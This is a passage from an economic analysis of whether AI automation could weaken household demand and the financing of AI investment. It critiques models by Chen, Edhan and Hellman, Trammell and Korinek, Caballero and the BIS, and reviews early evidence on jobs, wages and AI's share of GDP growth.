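yearly change in labour share = −(d × f) − (β × p) + ρ

The first term represents direct replacement, where d is the share of automatable tasks that firms have automated and f is the strength of AI's effect on workers' income. The second term represents the feedback from weak demand, where p is the gap between the sales firms expected and the sales they made, and β is how strongly firms respond by automating more. The last term, ρ, is the rate at which new kinds of work appear.

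Chen describes three regimes:

- New work appears at least as fast as AI replaces old work, and the labour share holds steady or rises.
- Replacement is faster, but the labour share settles at a lower level.
- Feedback overwhelms new work, and the labour share falls towards zero unless the government intervenes.

The proof meant to separate the last two regimes contains an error. In Chen's equations, a lower labour share reduces consumption, which widens the sales gap and lowers the labour share again. In the proof, this feedback instead pushes the labour share back to where it started, so stronger displacement makes the economy more stable, which contradicts the paper's claim.

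The paper's formula for the boundary doesn't follow from the proof either. With Chen's numbers, the third regime would begin when AI capability grew by about 44 to 46 per cent a year, yet the paper describes a simulation with 40 per cent growth as explosive. The regimes still usefully describe what might happen, but the paper doesn't establish how fast AI would have to improve to cause a collapse.

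Chen also ran 2,000 simulations with randomly chosen values. In the median run, new work absorbed the displaced workers, while about 14 per cent of runs produced a demand shortfall of more than 30 per cent. That share depends on the ranges from which Chen drew the values, so it is not the probability of a crisis.

Chen also makes the severe assumption that workers spend 85 per cent of their income and owners 15 per cent. Under that assumption, a fall of 10 percentage points in the labour share cuts consumption by 7 per cent of GDP. Chen acknowledges that estimates for owners are usually 30 to 40 per cent. If owners spent 35 per cent, consumption would fall by 5 per cent of GDP.

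The American labour share has fallen by about 19 per cent since 1960, to 56 per cent of business income. According to Chen's formula, that should have reduced consumption by about 9 per cent of GDP. Instead, consumption rose from about 61 to 68 per cent of GDP, as households borrowed more, received more government benefits and gained from rising house and share prices. A falling labour share doesn't have to reduce consumption, though a sudden fall would leave less time for other sources of spending to grow.

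### Why high earners matter

The effect of layoffs on spending depends heavily on who loses their job. Chen reports that the top fifth of American earners account for 47 to 50 per cent of consumer spending in estimates from household surveys, and 59 to 65 per cent in estimates that reconcile surveys with national accounts and wealth data. If this group lost a tenth of its income and cut its spending by a tenth, total consumption would fall by 4.7 to 6.5 per cent.

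Many of the jobs most exposed to AI are well paid. An Anthropic study described in IO+'s *AI's real labor impact* (2026) measured exposure partly by what people actually use AI for. Workers in the most exposed quarter earned 47 per cent more than workers with no exposure. But the top fifth by income also includes business owners and shareholders, who might gain from automation and spend more. Well-paid workers also tend to have savings, which can support their spending for a while if they are laid off.

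High earners also have large mortgages. Chen calculates the default risk for a borrower whose debt payments take two thirds of their income. A 20 per cent fall in income raises the risk from 2.1 to 18.1 per cent, and a 30 per cent fall raises it to about 40 per cent. But this borrower was already in trouble before the fall. If payments took 40 per cent of income instead, the same formula would put the risk below 1 per cent even after a 30 per cent fall. Long unemployment therefore threatens mortgage lenders more than moderate pay cuts do.

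### What could keep people spending

In February, Frank Flight, an analyst at the trading firm Citadel Securities, published a detailed reply to Citrini, arguing that productivity gains normally lower costs and raise real incomes. If AI made legal advice, software and medical paperwork much cheaper, people could buy more with the same pay, and even those who earned less might live as well as before. The benefit would be smaller for households that spend most of their income on rent or mortgage payments, which AI may do little to reduce.

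Owners' profits also support demand. Lichtenberg reports Citadel's point that companies reinvest profits or distribute them, governments tax them, and shareholders spend some of what they receive. Rising share prices could also encourage owners to spend more. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas tested the effect of owners' spending by assuming that owners spend part of their profits in the sector. In the example with the $70 saving, owners would have to spend at least half their profits there to remove the problem. They are usually estimated to spend 30 to 40 per cent, and that includes what they buy from other sectors. Their spending would therefore reduce the fall in demand but probably not prevent it without more investment.

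New work has been the most important remedy in the past. John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that rising productivity would lead to a 15-hour working week. Citadel argues that he underestimated how many new things people would want, and that satisfying those wants created jobs. AI could also increase demand for human work by making services affordable to more people. For example, more patients might go to doctors for treatment if AI help with diagnosis were cheap.

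But the adjustment can take a long time. In Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, output per person rose while wages stagnated, a period the economic historian Robert Allen named "Engels' pause". The new technology eventually raised living standards, but even a ten-year pause would outlast many of the loans that finance AI chips.

Central banks could also cut interest rates to encourage borrowing and spending, although Chen doubts that this would restore workers' share of income.

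Slow adoption may be the best reason to doubt a sudden collapse. Loeber warns in *Contra Citrini7* against underestimating how slowly institutions change. Companies have to check AI's work, settle who is liable for mistakes and reorganise their staff. Anthropic's study found that AI could in theory handle 94 per cent of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, but people were using it for only 33 per cent. Citadel pointed out that daily use of generative AI at work was stable and that job postings for software engineers had risen by 11 per cent in a year. Those figures date from early 2026, and AI agents have improved greatly since then.

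The cost of computing power could also slow automation. Flight argued that replacing office workers on a large scale would take orders of magnitude more computing power, which would push up its price. If running AI for a task cost more than paying a person, employers would keep the person. This suggests that Citrini's loop would slow itself, because if lower demand cut AI funding, companies would add less computing power and could automate less new work. The effect would be weak, though, because existing models would keep running and better software could make them cheaper to use.

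### Jobs, pay and spending so far

In the largest American study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records for millions of workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of young workers in less exposed ones. A year earlier, the gap was 13 per cent, according to The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds*. Employment of young workers fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed 40 per cent of jobs and rose by 10 per cent in the rest.

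The study's design rules out some other explanations. In the 2025 version, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen followed individual workers' monthly records and controlled for shocks to each firm, so a bad year at one company should not look like an effect of AI. In the 2026 version, the gap remained after they excluded technology firms and allowed for higher interest rates and remote work. But it shrank when they controlled for education, part of it began before generative AI, and it was smaller in national surveys. They therefore call their findings early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused.

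Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing staff, and base pay did not adjust. Experienced workers had no comparable employment gap. This age difference matters for demand because people in their early twenties earn and spend less than older workers. The high earners in Chen's scenario have largely kept their jobs.

In a second American study, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for higher unemployment in a government household survey up to August 2026. They compared graduates aged 22 to 25 with older graduates and with young people without degrees, and compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers. Unemployment among recent graduates had not risen significantly, even when they included people who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one. Both studies could be right if young people shut out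 of exposed jobs found work elsewhere, perhaps for less money.

Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI*, a Banque de France article, that in France, too, permanent hires of young people have fallen more since late 2022 in occupations more exposed to AI than in others. Fewer contracts also ended, and total employment changed about as much at firms that used AI heavily as at other firms.

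Some industries show larger losses. Goldman Sachs studied more than 800 occupations in developed economies and found that call-centre employment was below its earlier trend by 39 per cent in the United States, 33 per cent in Canada and 27 per cent in Germany, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Job Shock Hits Young Workers First*. AI may not be the only cause, since companies can also move call centres abroad. In South Korea, employment of people aged 15 to 29 fell by 268,000 in highly exposed industries between June 2022 and June 2026, while employment of people in their fifties rose there by 173,000. The country's ageing population probably explains some of that shift.

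Evidence that AI has lowered wages is weak. Chen compared 22 occupational groups and found that pay rose more slowly in those most exposed to AI between 2019 and 2023. But pay in those groups had already risen more slowly between 2015 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. After Chen subtracted the earlier trend, the remaining difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Workers' accounts also suggest that few have lost jobs to AI so far. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in July and August 2026. About 3 per cent said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, while 6 per cent said they had found a job that did not exist before AI. People who were never hired may not know that AI was the reason, so the survey could miss much of the effect on young workers.

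No published study appears to have measured whether people in exposed occupations have cut their spending. Someone who fears a layoff might save more before losing any income, which employment records would not show. But so far, job losses have mostly affected young workers, many of whom seem to have found other jobs. Neither the fall in high earners' income nor the resulting fall in demand has appeared on the scale that Citrini and Chen describe. The latest American data are from August 2026, too early to show the effects of models released in the autumn.

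### How lower spending would reach AI's funders

A lasting fall in household spending would affect each source of money for AI investment differently. Shops would bid less for advertisements, which would reduce Alphabet's and Meta's cash. Businesses with fewer staff and weaker sales would buy fewer software subscriptions and less cloud computing from Microsoft and Amazon. Pension funds and insurers would receive smaller contributions and buy fewer new bonds. Private lenders that had lost money on mortgages or software companies would demand higher interest on loans for chips and data centres. Shareholders who expected lower profits would pay less for new shares. Gulf states would have less to invest if weaker demand for oil pushed down its price. AI companies would lose some household subscriptions but might sell more to employers that wanted to cut costs, at least until those employers ran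 short of customers.

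## Whether automated production could finance its own growth

Even if an automated economy could sell everything it produced, its people and companies would still have to save enough to pay for the next round of machines. Saving here means all income not spent on consumption, including profits that companies keep. Low saving and weak demand are nearly opposite problems, because owners who spend little buy less from shops but have more money to invest in data centres. In the earlier example, moving $1 trillion a year from workers to owners cut consumption by $600 billion and raised saving by the same amount.

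That result depends on owners saving more of their income than workers do. If owners save less, automation can reduce the money available for further automation.

### How better machines can reduce investment

Sachs and Kotlikoff's *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (2012) models people who live for two periods. The young do unskilled work and invest half their wages in machines and in their own skills. The old spend all the income from both investments, so wages pay for every machine.

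Machines in this model do the same work as the young. When each machine suddenly becomes ten times as productive, wages and saving fall. The table uses the model's own units.

| | Before | When machines improve | Two periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage of a young worker | 5.10 | 2.53 | 2.03 |
| Stock of machines | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.57 |
| Stock of skills | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0.44 |
| Total output | 18.11 | 51.88 | 22.66 |

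Saving drops from about 14 per cent of output to 4.5 per cent, and the stock of machines halves. Output still ends 25 per cent higher than it began, because each remaining machine produces far more. The shortage of saving eliminates most of the initial gain. If a government takes some machines from the old, reinvests in them and pays the income to the young, the stock of machines nearly doubles instead.

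*Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2015) adds software and finds a worse outcome. In its model, skilled workers write code, which companies combine with physical capital to make goods. At first, code lasts only one period. Then a new technology lets 70 per cent of it survive into the next. Coders initially benefit and wages rise by 7.6 per cent, but the growing stock of old code gradually replaces them. Wages end up 24.8 per cent below their starting level, the capital stock falls by 65 per cent and national income falls by 4.2 per cent.

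Lower wages explain only part of the fall in capital. Savers also spend money on the rights to existing code, which leaves less for new equipment.

The result depends heavily on how much people save. Young workers in that simulation save 20 per cent of their income. If they save 85 per cent, national income ends 16.8 per cent higher, even though the capital stock still shrinks. *Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015) also finds that better robots are more likely to harm later generations when saving is low. In some versions of the model, small improvements do harm while large ones help.

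These models probably exaggerate the danger to AI's funding because they assume that the old consume all their wealth. In reality, companies reinvest profits and many people leave inheritances. Benzell and colleagues acknowledge that if families planned for their descendants as they do for themselves, a shortage of capital would raise interest rates and encourage more saving, but they cite strong evidence that most families don't plan this way. Still, each period in their model lasts 30 to 40 years, so it is of little use for judging whether AI companies can raise money in 2028.

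### When machines earn enough to pay for more machines

Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when automation would no longer need workers' savings. Their model has three inputs:

- physical capital, K, such as buildings and equipment
- human labour, L
- artificial labour, Λ, which does tasks that people would otherwise do, but which owners can buy and expand like a machine

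AI does a share β of all tasks and people do the rest. Human and artificial labour form a combined input, M, which works with physical capital to produce output, Y:

M = [(1 − β) × a^θ × L^ρ + β × Λ^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y = K^α × M^(1−α)

The term a^θ measures how much AI helps people with the tasks they still do. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily AI can replace people.

Owners of physical capital receive a share α of output. The remaining 1 − α is labour-type income, and AI's owners receive a share q of that. If owners of capital save a fraction σ_K of their income and owners of AI save σ_Λ, then

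non-labour saving = [σ_K × α + σ_Λ × (1 − α) × q] × Y

Workers save a fraction σ_L of their own income, which adds σ_L × (1 − α) × (1 − q) × Y.

Automation has its own costs. Owners must replace worn-out equipment, maintain their AI systems and pay to automate more tasks. The breakaway surplus is what remains after those costs:

B = non-labour saving − required investment

Automation breakaway occurs when B reaches zero or more. Workers may still save after that point, but automation can continue without their money.

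Breakaway is easier to reach than the point at which AI companies can cover their spending from their own sales, because non-labour saving includes profits from every kind of capital. The advertising profits that Alphabet invests in data centres count, for example. Those profits still depend on household spending, as do the rents and retail profits in the formula.

### An example with two saving rates

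Edhan and Hellman give no numerical example, so the figures below are hypothetical. Suppose that capital earns 35 per cent of output (α = 0.35), its owners save 40 per cent of their income, workers save 8 per cent of theirs, and automation needs investment equal to 19 per cent of output. All savings in the table are percentages of output.

| Saving rate of AI's owners | AI's share of labour-type income (q) | Non-labour saving | Workers' saving | Total saving | Breakaway surplus |
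|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 16.6 | 4.7 | 21.3 | −2.4 |
| 40% | 30% | 21.8 | 3.6 | 25.4 | +2.8 |
| 5% | 10% | 14.3 | 4.7 | 19.0 | −4.7 |
| 5% | 30% | 15.0 | 3.6 | 18.6 | −4.0 |

If AI's owners save 40 per cent, breakaway comes once AI earns about 19 per cent of labour-type income, while people still earn the rest. Breakaway depends on how much owners save and how much automation costs, so it can come long before full automation.

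When AI's owners save only 5 per cent, total saving is at first just enough to fund the programme. As income shifts to them from workers, who save 8 per cent, total saving falls to 18.6 per cent of output, which is too little. Even full automation would not close the gap, because non-labour saving could never exceed 17.3 per cent of output.

Whether AI's owners save more than the workers it replaces is therefore crucial. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) cites research by Andrew Berg and colleagues finding that people who live mainly on capital income save more than people who live mainly on wages. It also cites models in which retirees own most of the capital and spend it quickly. Today's AI companies fit the high-saving case, since OpenAI and Anthropic spend more than they earn and hyperscalers invest most of their operating cash flow. Older companies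 often return cash to shareholders, as Alphabet did until 2026, and the shareholders may spend it.

### Whether breakaway lasts

An economy can reach breakaway and then lose it if the cost of automation rises faster than non-labour saving. Edhan and Hellman call breakaway viable if the surplus never falls below its required level once the economy has reached it. In their simplest case, owners maintain their existing capital and AI while automating more tasks. At the point where the surplus has just reached zero, a small step must satisfy

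[σ_K × α + σ_Λ × (1 − α) × q] × ΔY + σ_Λ × (1 − α) × Y × Δq ≥ extra cost of automation

where Δ means a change. The first part is the output effect, which is the extra saving from a larger economy. The second is the income-composition effect, which comes from moving income from workers to AI's owners.

Each step of automation costs more as fewer tasks remain. If the pace of automation stays the same, a step costs five times as much when AI does 90 per cent of tasks as when it does half. In the model, the required pace can slow near full automation, which could stop the cost from growing without limit.

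The income-composition effect can sustain breakaway even when further automation reduces output. Output can fall if owners assign more tasks to AI before they have enough AI capacity to do them well. Suppose AI's share of labour-type income rises from 30 to 32 per cent while output falls from 100 to 99. With the higher saving rate, non-labour saving rises from 21.8 to 22.1, so breakaway would last if the extra cost of automation were less than 0.3. Owners' income would rise from 54.5 to 55.2, so they could gain from this step even though workers would lose 1.7.

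Adding AI capacity always increases non-labour saving in the model, but the extra upkeep can exceed that increase. In the example where output is 100 and AI earns 30 per cent of labour-type income, with ρ set at 0.6, one per cent more AI capacity adds about 0.075 to non-labour saving. If a quarter of AI capital wears out each year, as Wachter and Wachter assume, the extra upkeep is 0.05 when the existing AI stock is worth 20 and 0.10 when it is worth 40. In the second case, expansion moves the economy away from breakaway. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) also finds that more AI capital can raise or lower growth, because consumption and the upkeep of both kinds of capital can outweigh the gain in productivity.

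Breakaway can happen without wages falling. In Edhan and Hellman's model, extra AI capacity raises total labour income if ρ is below 1 − α, which is 0.65 in this example. AI would then partly replace workers but also make the economy productive enough to raise their pay. Above 0.65, the same expansion lowers labour income and the saving that comes from that income.

The number of jobs that still need people can be a misleading guide to how much workers save. If every job has five essential tasks and AI can do 90 per cent of all tasks, spread randomly across jobs, 41 per cent of jobs still need a person for at least one task. But workers' saving depends on their total pay, which can fall as automation nears completion even while average pay in the remaining jobs rises.

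Investors might reduce their use of workers' savings before those savings run out. Edhan and Hellman assume that outside money has drawbacks, such as fees or loss of control, and that replacing it quickly is expensive. Investors who expect labour income to shrink may then start replacing workers' savings while those savings are still worth using. A decline in borrowing from pension funds would therefore not prove that AI had reached breakaway.

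### Saving does not guarantee investment or customers

The model assigns a fixed saving rate to each kind of income, so a retired teacher and a billionaire would save the same fraction of their AI profits. In practice, the effect of automation on saving would depend on who owned the shares and how their price changed. The economist Ricardo Caballero has studied a model in which saving depends on wealth.

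The model also assumes that all saving becomes investment. Real savers can buy existing shares or houses, and the seller may spend the money instead of building anything. They can also lend to governments or to companies that have nothing to do with AI. Non-labour saving is 21.8 per cent of output, so these uses could leave less than the 19 per cent that automation needs.

Demand never falls short in the model either, so everything produced is sold. To see why this matters, take the example with output of 100 and total saving of 25.4, where consumers buy 74.6 and investors buy the rest. Suppose new machines raise capacity to 110, but investment stays at 25.4. If people still spend 74.6 per cent of their income, producing 110 would raise consumption only to 82.1, and 2.5 of the output would go unsold. Companies would cut production until output returned to 100, leaving the extra capacity idle.

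A fall in investment would be worse. If investors bought only the 19 that automation requires, sales would have to fall until saving also equalled 19:

output = investment / saving rate = 19 / 0.254 = about 75

Non-labour saving would then be only 16.3, and the surplus of 2.8 would become a shortfall of 2.7. An economy could therefore pass the breakaway test at full production and fail it once companies stopped investing all the available savings. This calculation leaves out foreign trade and government and holds saving rates and prices fixed. Lower interest rates or prices could encourage enough spending to prevent much of the fall.

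The owners of machines could also keep demand high by buying more machines. An economy that mostly made machines for producing more machines would need few ordinary consumers while it grew. But if investors decided they had enough machines, demand would fall unless owners consumed much more or other buyers made up for the lost investment.

### Machines that build machines

Trammell and Korinek examine what would happen if machines could do all the work of producing more machines. Their simplest version is

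yearly growth of the machine stock = s × A − d

where A is the value of what $1 of machines produces in a year, s is the fraction of that output that people invest, and d is the fraction of machines that wears out. No human labour appears in the formula, so a shortage of workers cannot slow the growth.

If machines still need people to work with them, adding more machines eventually produces little extra output. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) explains that capital accumulation alone can sustain growth if machines can readily substitute for workers. If machines and workers mainly complement each other, long-run growth also requires technology that makes workers more productive.

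The number of machines that reproduce themselves may still grow slowly or even shrink. The table assumes that a quarter of the machines wear out each year.

| Yearly output per $1 of machines | Growth if people invest 20% of output | Growth if people invest 40% | Growth if people invest everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | −15% | −5% | +25% |
| $1.00 | −5% | +15% | +75% |
| $2.00 | +15% | +55% | +175% |

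Wachter and Wachter estimate that hyperscaler investment will grow by 44 per cent in 2027. That rate would be very hard to sustain if automated production had to finance its own growth. If people invested 40 per cent of output, each dollar of machines would have to produce about $1.73 a year.

Today's AI industry is far from that level. Annual investment is about five times generative AI's annual sales, although many of the new data centres have not opened yet. Trammell and Korinek also report little sign of self-reproducing growth in the supply chains for robots and computers up to 2025.

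Growth could accelerate if technology kept increasing what each machine produced. A higher return might lead people to save more or less, but Trammell and Korinek show that saving would not normally fall fast enough to stop the acceleration. It would do so only if investors came to value extra future consumption much less, very quickly, as they became richer. This is a serious challenge to the older models, in which young workers save the same fraction of their income whatever the interest rate and the old invest nothing.

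Natural resources could also slow this growth. Trammell and Korinek consider a case in which land and other resources always earn 5 per cent of income. If technology improved by 1 per cent a year, full automation would raise long-run growth from about 1.5 per cent to 20 per cent. Without better technology, adding machines could not keep the economy growing forever. Shortages of power and chip factories could slow growth much sooner.

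Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a similarly optimistic conclusion about growth. In the paper's model, AI can do all economically valuable work if it has enough compute. The economy eventually automates every task that growth depends on, such as producing energy, though people may keep some jobs in hospitality or the arts. Output then grows at the same rate as compute. If AI also does scientific research, output grows even faster, because new ideas make compute more productive.

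In Restrepo's model, workers' share of income approaches zero, but their total pay does not fall below its level before AI, provided that compute and human skills are the only scarce inputs. Workers could then save as many dollars as before, even as their savings became tiny relative to the economy. However, the model assumes that compute keeps growing and leaves out who pays for it, so it does not show that the economy would save enough to fund that growth.

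Edhan and Hellman define breakaway for a particular investment programme, so it does not determine how fast automation can grow. In the example where owners save 40 per cent of their income, the programme requires investment of 19 per cent of output, and automation breaks away when AI earns 19 per cent of labour-type income. If a faster programme required 38 per cent of output, AI would have to earn 92 per cent of labour-type income. A programme that required more than 40 per cent could not finance itself even if AI did all the work.

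## How a loss of confidence spreads between AI investment and the economy

A loss of confidence could cut AI's funding well before automation had much effect on jobs. The damage could spread in both directions between AI investment and the wider economy, which now depend on each other. Data-centre construction adds to growth, and the rise in technology shares has made many households richer and more willing to spend. If share prices fell, those households might spend less, which would reduce the hyperscalers' revenue. If companies then cut their investment, the economy would slow further and investors would have another reason to sell.

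### How much AI adds to American growth

Buying imported goods does not raise a country's GDP. TechRadar's *'Basically zero'* reports that imported parts make up roughly 75 per cent of a data centre's cost. At that share, a $1 billion data centre in Texas would include about $750 million of imports. Statisticians would count $1 billion of investment and subtract the imports, so the project would add about $250 million to GDP.

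Estimates that leave out imports can be far too high. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of American economic growth in the first half of 2025. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, put AI's contribution to growth that year at "basically zero", according to Gizmodo.

Later estimates fall between the two. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) adds up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtracts net imports of computers and parts. *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (Axios, 2026) gives their results for two quarters. *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (Knightley, 2026) makes a similar calculation for the bank ING.

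| Period | Before subtracting imports | After subtracting imports | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.75 percentage points | 0.14 points | Soto and colleagues, in Axios |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1.18 points | 0.73 points | Soto and colleagues, in Axios |
| Year to the second quarter of 2026 | 44% of growth | 36% of growth | Knightley |

The economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, so AI contributed about a third of that growth. Knightley also estimates AI's share at about a third for 2026, after allowing for software and computers unrelated to AI.

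Imports would also reduce the effect of a slump on the United States. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI investment in the country will be $581 billion in 2026. If that fell by half, companies would spend about $290 billion less. But if three quarters of that money would have gone on imports, American production would directly fall by only about $73 billion, or 0.2 per cent of GDP. Much of the rest would be lost sales for Asian chipmakers.

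### Deutsche Bank's warning, a year later

In September 2025, George Saravelos, the head of currency research at Deutsche Bank, warned that the United States would be in or close to a recession without technology spending. Tangermann, in *Deutsche Bank Issues Grim Warning for AI Industry*, quotes him as saying that investment would have to "remain parabolic" to keep adding to growth, which Saravelos thought highly unlikely.

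His doubts about spending proved wrong for the following year. By February 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest $610 billion that year, about 70 per cent more than in 2025 (The Decoder, *Big Tech commits at least $610 billion to AI*, 2026). By the end of October, five companies planned to spend as much as $828 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, 2026). The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter, which Brown attributes to an upward revision to AI investment, software and consumer spending (*U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026).

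His claim about a recession is harder to test. If Hatzius is right about imports, AI spending did little to prevent one. Knightley also thinks technology spending displaced other business investment, which fell year over year for six consecutive quarters up to early 2026, so some of that investment might have gone ahead without the AI boom.

Saravelos also set too strict a condition. AI investment can add the same number of percentage points to GDP growth each year if it rises by about the same share of GDP, so its percentage growth can slow. On Wachter and Wachter's figures, the boost before subtracting imports would be only slightly smaller in 2027 than in 2026, even though spending growth would more than halve. But if spending levelled off in 2028, as JPMorgan expects, the boost would disappear and the economy would slow, even if the hyperscalers remained comfortably profitable.

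### What households would lose in a crash

American households' financial assets grew from $109 trillion to $142 trillion in the three and a half years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Knightley assumes households spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar of wealth, which comes to about $500 billion of extra spending over the period. He spreads this evenly and gets $144 billion a year, or 0.44 per cent of GDP.

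The effect could be larger, because economists often treat such a figure as extra spending each year for as long as the wealth lasts. On that reading, the gain now supports about $500 billion of spending a year, or 1.5 per cent of GDP. However, AI did not cause all of the $33 trillion gain.

Knightley's figure of 1.5 cents also depends on who owns the shares. He cites Federal Reserve research which found that the richest fifth of households by income spend 0.8 cents of each extra dollar of wealth, while the rest spend about 7.5 cents. The average is 1.5 cents only if the richest fifth receive about 90 per cent of the gain. They hold 72 per cent of all wealth, but a larger proportion of shares.

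If a crash destroyed a third of the gain, or $11 trillion, and households cut their annual spending by 1.5 cents for each dollar of wealth lost, they would spend $165 billion less a year. At 2.6 cents, the average that the Federal Reserve research found for the years before 2020, the cut would be $286 billion. These cuts equal 0.7 to 1.3 per cent of consumer spending. In the earlier example of automation, moving $1 trillion a year from wages to owners cut spending by $600 billion. Households would have to lose between $23 trillion and $40 trillion of wealth to cut their spending by that much.

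Gita Gopinath, a former senior official at the International Monetary Fund, estimated in October 2025 that a crash on the scale of the dot-com collapse would cost American households more than $20 trillion. She expected it to reduce consumption growth by 3.5 percentage points and GDP growth by about two.

Spending could also weaken if wealth merely stopped growing. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) estimates that flat real household wealth in 2026 would take about one percentage point off consumption growth and two thirds of a point off GDP growth. A fall of about 7 per cent in the S&P 500 between June and December would keep wealth flat.

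Smaller share sales and wider credit spreads would probably hurt AI companies sooner than losing customers would. A 1 per cent fall in consumer spending would hurt advertising, but Alphabet and Meta could cope with that more easily than CoreWeave could cope with being unable to sell bonds.

### How a boom can outlast the optimism behind it

A crash does not necessarily undo everything that investors paid for. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026), a working paper revised in July 2026, argues that temporary overvaluation can leave an economy permanently richer if it lasts long enough.

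The model starts with Tobin's q, the market value of installed capital divided by the cost of replacing it. When q is high, companies gain by building more:

yearly growth of capital = ψ × ln(q) − δ

Here ψ measures how strongly investment responds to valuation, and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. In the paper's example, ψ is 0.4 and δ is 5 per cent, so capital grows only if q is above about 1.13. It grows by 5.5 per cent a year when q is 1.3 and shrinks by 5 per cent a year when q is 1.

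AI capital does work that people used to do, which moves income to its owners. They save more as they become richer, so they accept a lower return on their wealth. In the long run, the real interest rate is

R = ρ / (1 + θ × W)

where W is the owners' wealth, ρ is the return they would require if wealth did not affect their saving, and θ is the strength of their wish to accumulate wealth.

These two forces create a low-capital state, a high-capital state and a threshold between them. Below the threshold, capital earns less than its owners require, so the economy drifts back to the low state. Once companies deploy AI, they expand it together with ordinary capital, which temporarily stops the return from falling. The return that owners require keeps falling as they get richer, so above the threshold capital earns more than they require. The economy then grows towards the high state until limits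 on power, data or companies' ability to use AI reduce the return again.

The table applies Caballero's equations to the paper's example values.

| | Low-capital state | Threshold | High-capital state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital stock | 1.15 | 1.28 | 1.53 |
| Output (low state = 100) | 100 | 104 | 111 |
| Wage (low state = 100) | 100 | 101 | 104 |
| Workers' share of income | 66.7% | 65.0% | 62.3% |
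| Long-run real interest rate | 3.0% | 2.9% | 2.6% |

Investors who price capital correctly never leave the low state, because the high state's prices make sense only once the capital exists. Optimism can move the economy across. If investors expect an extra return of x on AI capital, they pay more for it, q rises and companies build. When the extra return fails to appear, investors gradually learn that they were wrong:

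x after t years = x_0 / (1 + h × t)

where x_0 is the return they first expected and h measures how fast they learn. Caballero gives two examples that both start with an expected extra return of 5 percentage points. Where investors learn slowly, they still expect 3.3 points after ten years, and the transition succeeds. Where they learn fast, the expectation would fall below half a point by then, and the transition fails.

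Interest rates rise during the boom because investors who expect high returns from AI will not lend for less, and because the extra building competes with consumption for resources. Owners put off some of their own spending to pay for this building. If the transition succeeds, interest rates then fall below their starting level because the owners are richer and want to save more.

The lasting effect of the correction depends on its timing. If investors lose their optimism before capital reaches the threshold, q drops sharply, companies replace only some of the equipment that wears out, and the economy returns to the low state. If the correction comes later, share prices still fall, but the capital stays because owners' saving can now sustain it. This threshold resembles automation breakaway, but it depends on the return owners require as well as how much they save.

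Caballero says the figures are illustrative, so the model cannot show how close today's economy is to a threshold, or whether one exists. The model also leaves out most of the ways a crash could hurt workers. Its workers hold no assets, so falling share prices cannot reduce their savings, and the supply of labour is fixed, so there is no unemployment. Wages never fall below their starting level, even if the boom fails. An early correction could be much more harmful in a version of the model that included layoffs and workers' pensions.

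Some evidence links optimism about AI to higher investment. The San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026) measured companies' attitudes to AI from their calls with investors and found that all the growth in public companies' capital spending and research funding came from the largest firms that were positive about AI. But those firms may be positive because they already have customers for AI, so the finding does not prove that optimism caused the spending.

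### When competition leads companies to invest too much

The boom Caballero describes is useful if it lasts. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, treats much of the same spending as waste. In its model, companies compete for a few dominant positions, and each ignores the losses it causes its rivals.

A simpler contest illustrates the problem. Five companies compete for a market worth $1 trillion, and each wins a share equal to its share of their total spending. If the other four each spend $160 billion, the fifth makes the most profit by also spending $160 billion. Together they spend $800 billion and make a profit of $200 billion. If they all spent half as much, each would win the same share and their combined profit would be $600 billion. If the market were worth only $700 billion, they would lose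 $100 billion at the higher level of spending and still make $300 billion at the lower one.

The BIS model adds debt, shares that companies hold in one another, and the advantage of building early. The paper uses company accounts and published deals to estimate that AI investment is about 1.5 times the level that would be best for society. The estimate rises to about three times that level if demand for AI responds less to lower prices.

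Debt makes a bust worse because companies in trouble have to sell specialised chips when few others want to buy them. Failure can also spread from one company to another through loans, contracts and shareholdings. The BIS warned in its annual report that disappointing returns could cause lenders to pull back suddenly and lead to a "protracted investment bust", according to American Banker.

The two models predict different effects from a delayed correction. In Caballero's model, the delay gives companies time to install enough capital, while in the BIS model a bigger boom ends in a deeper bust. Which model fits better depends on whether the equipment can still earn money after prices fall and how much debt its owners have to repay. Amazon could keep using its data centres through a crash, but an indebted start-up might have to sell its equipment.

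### Two earlier booms

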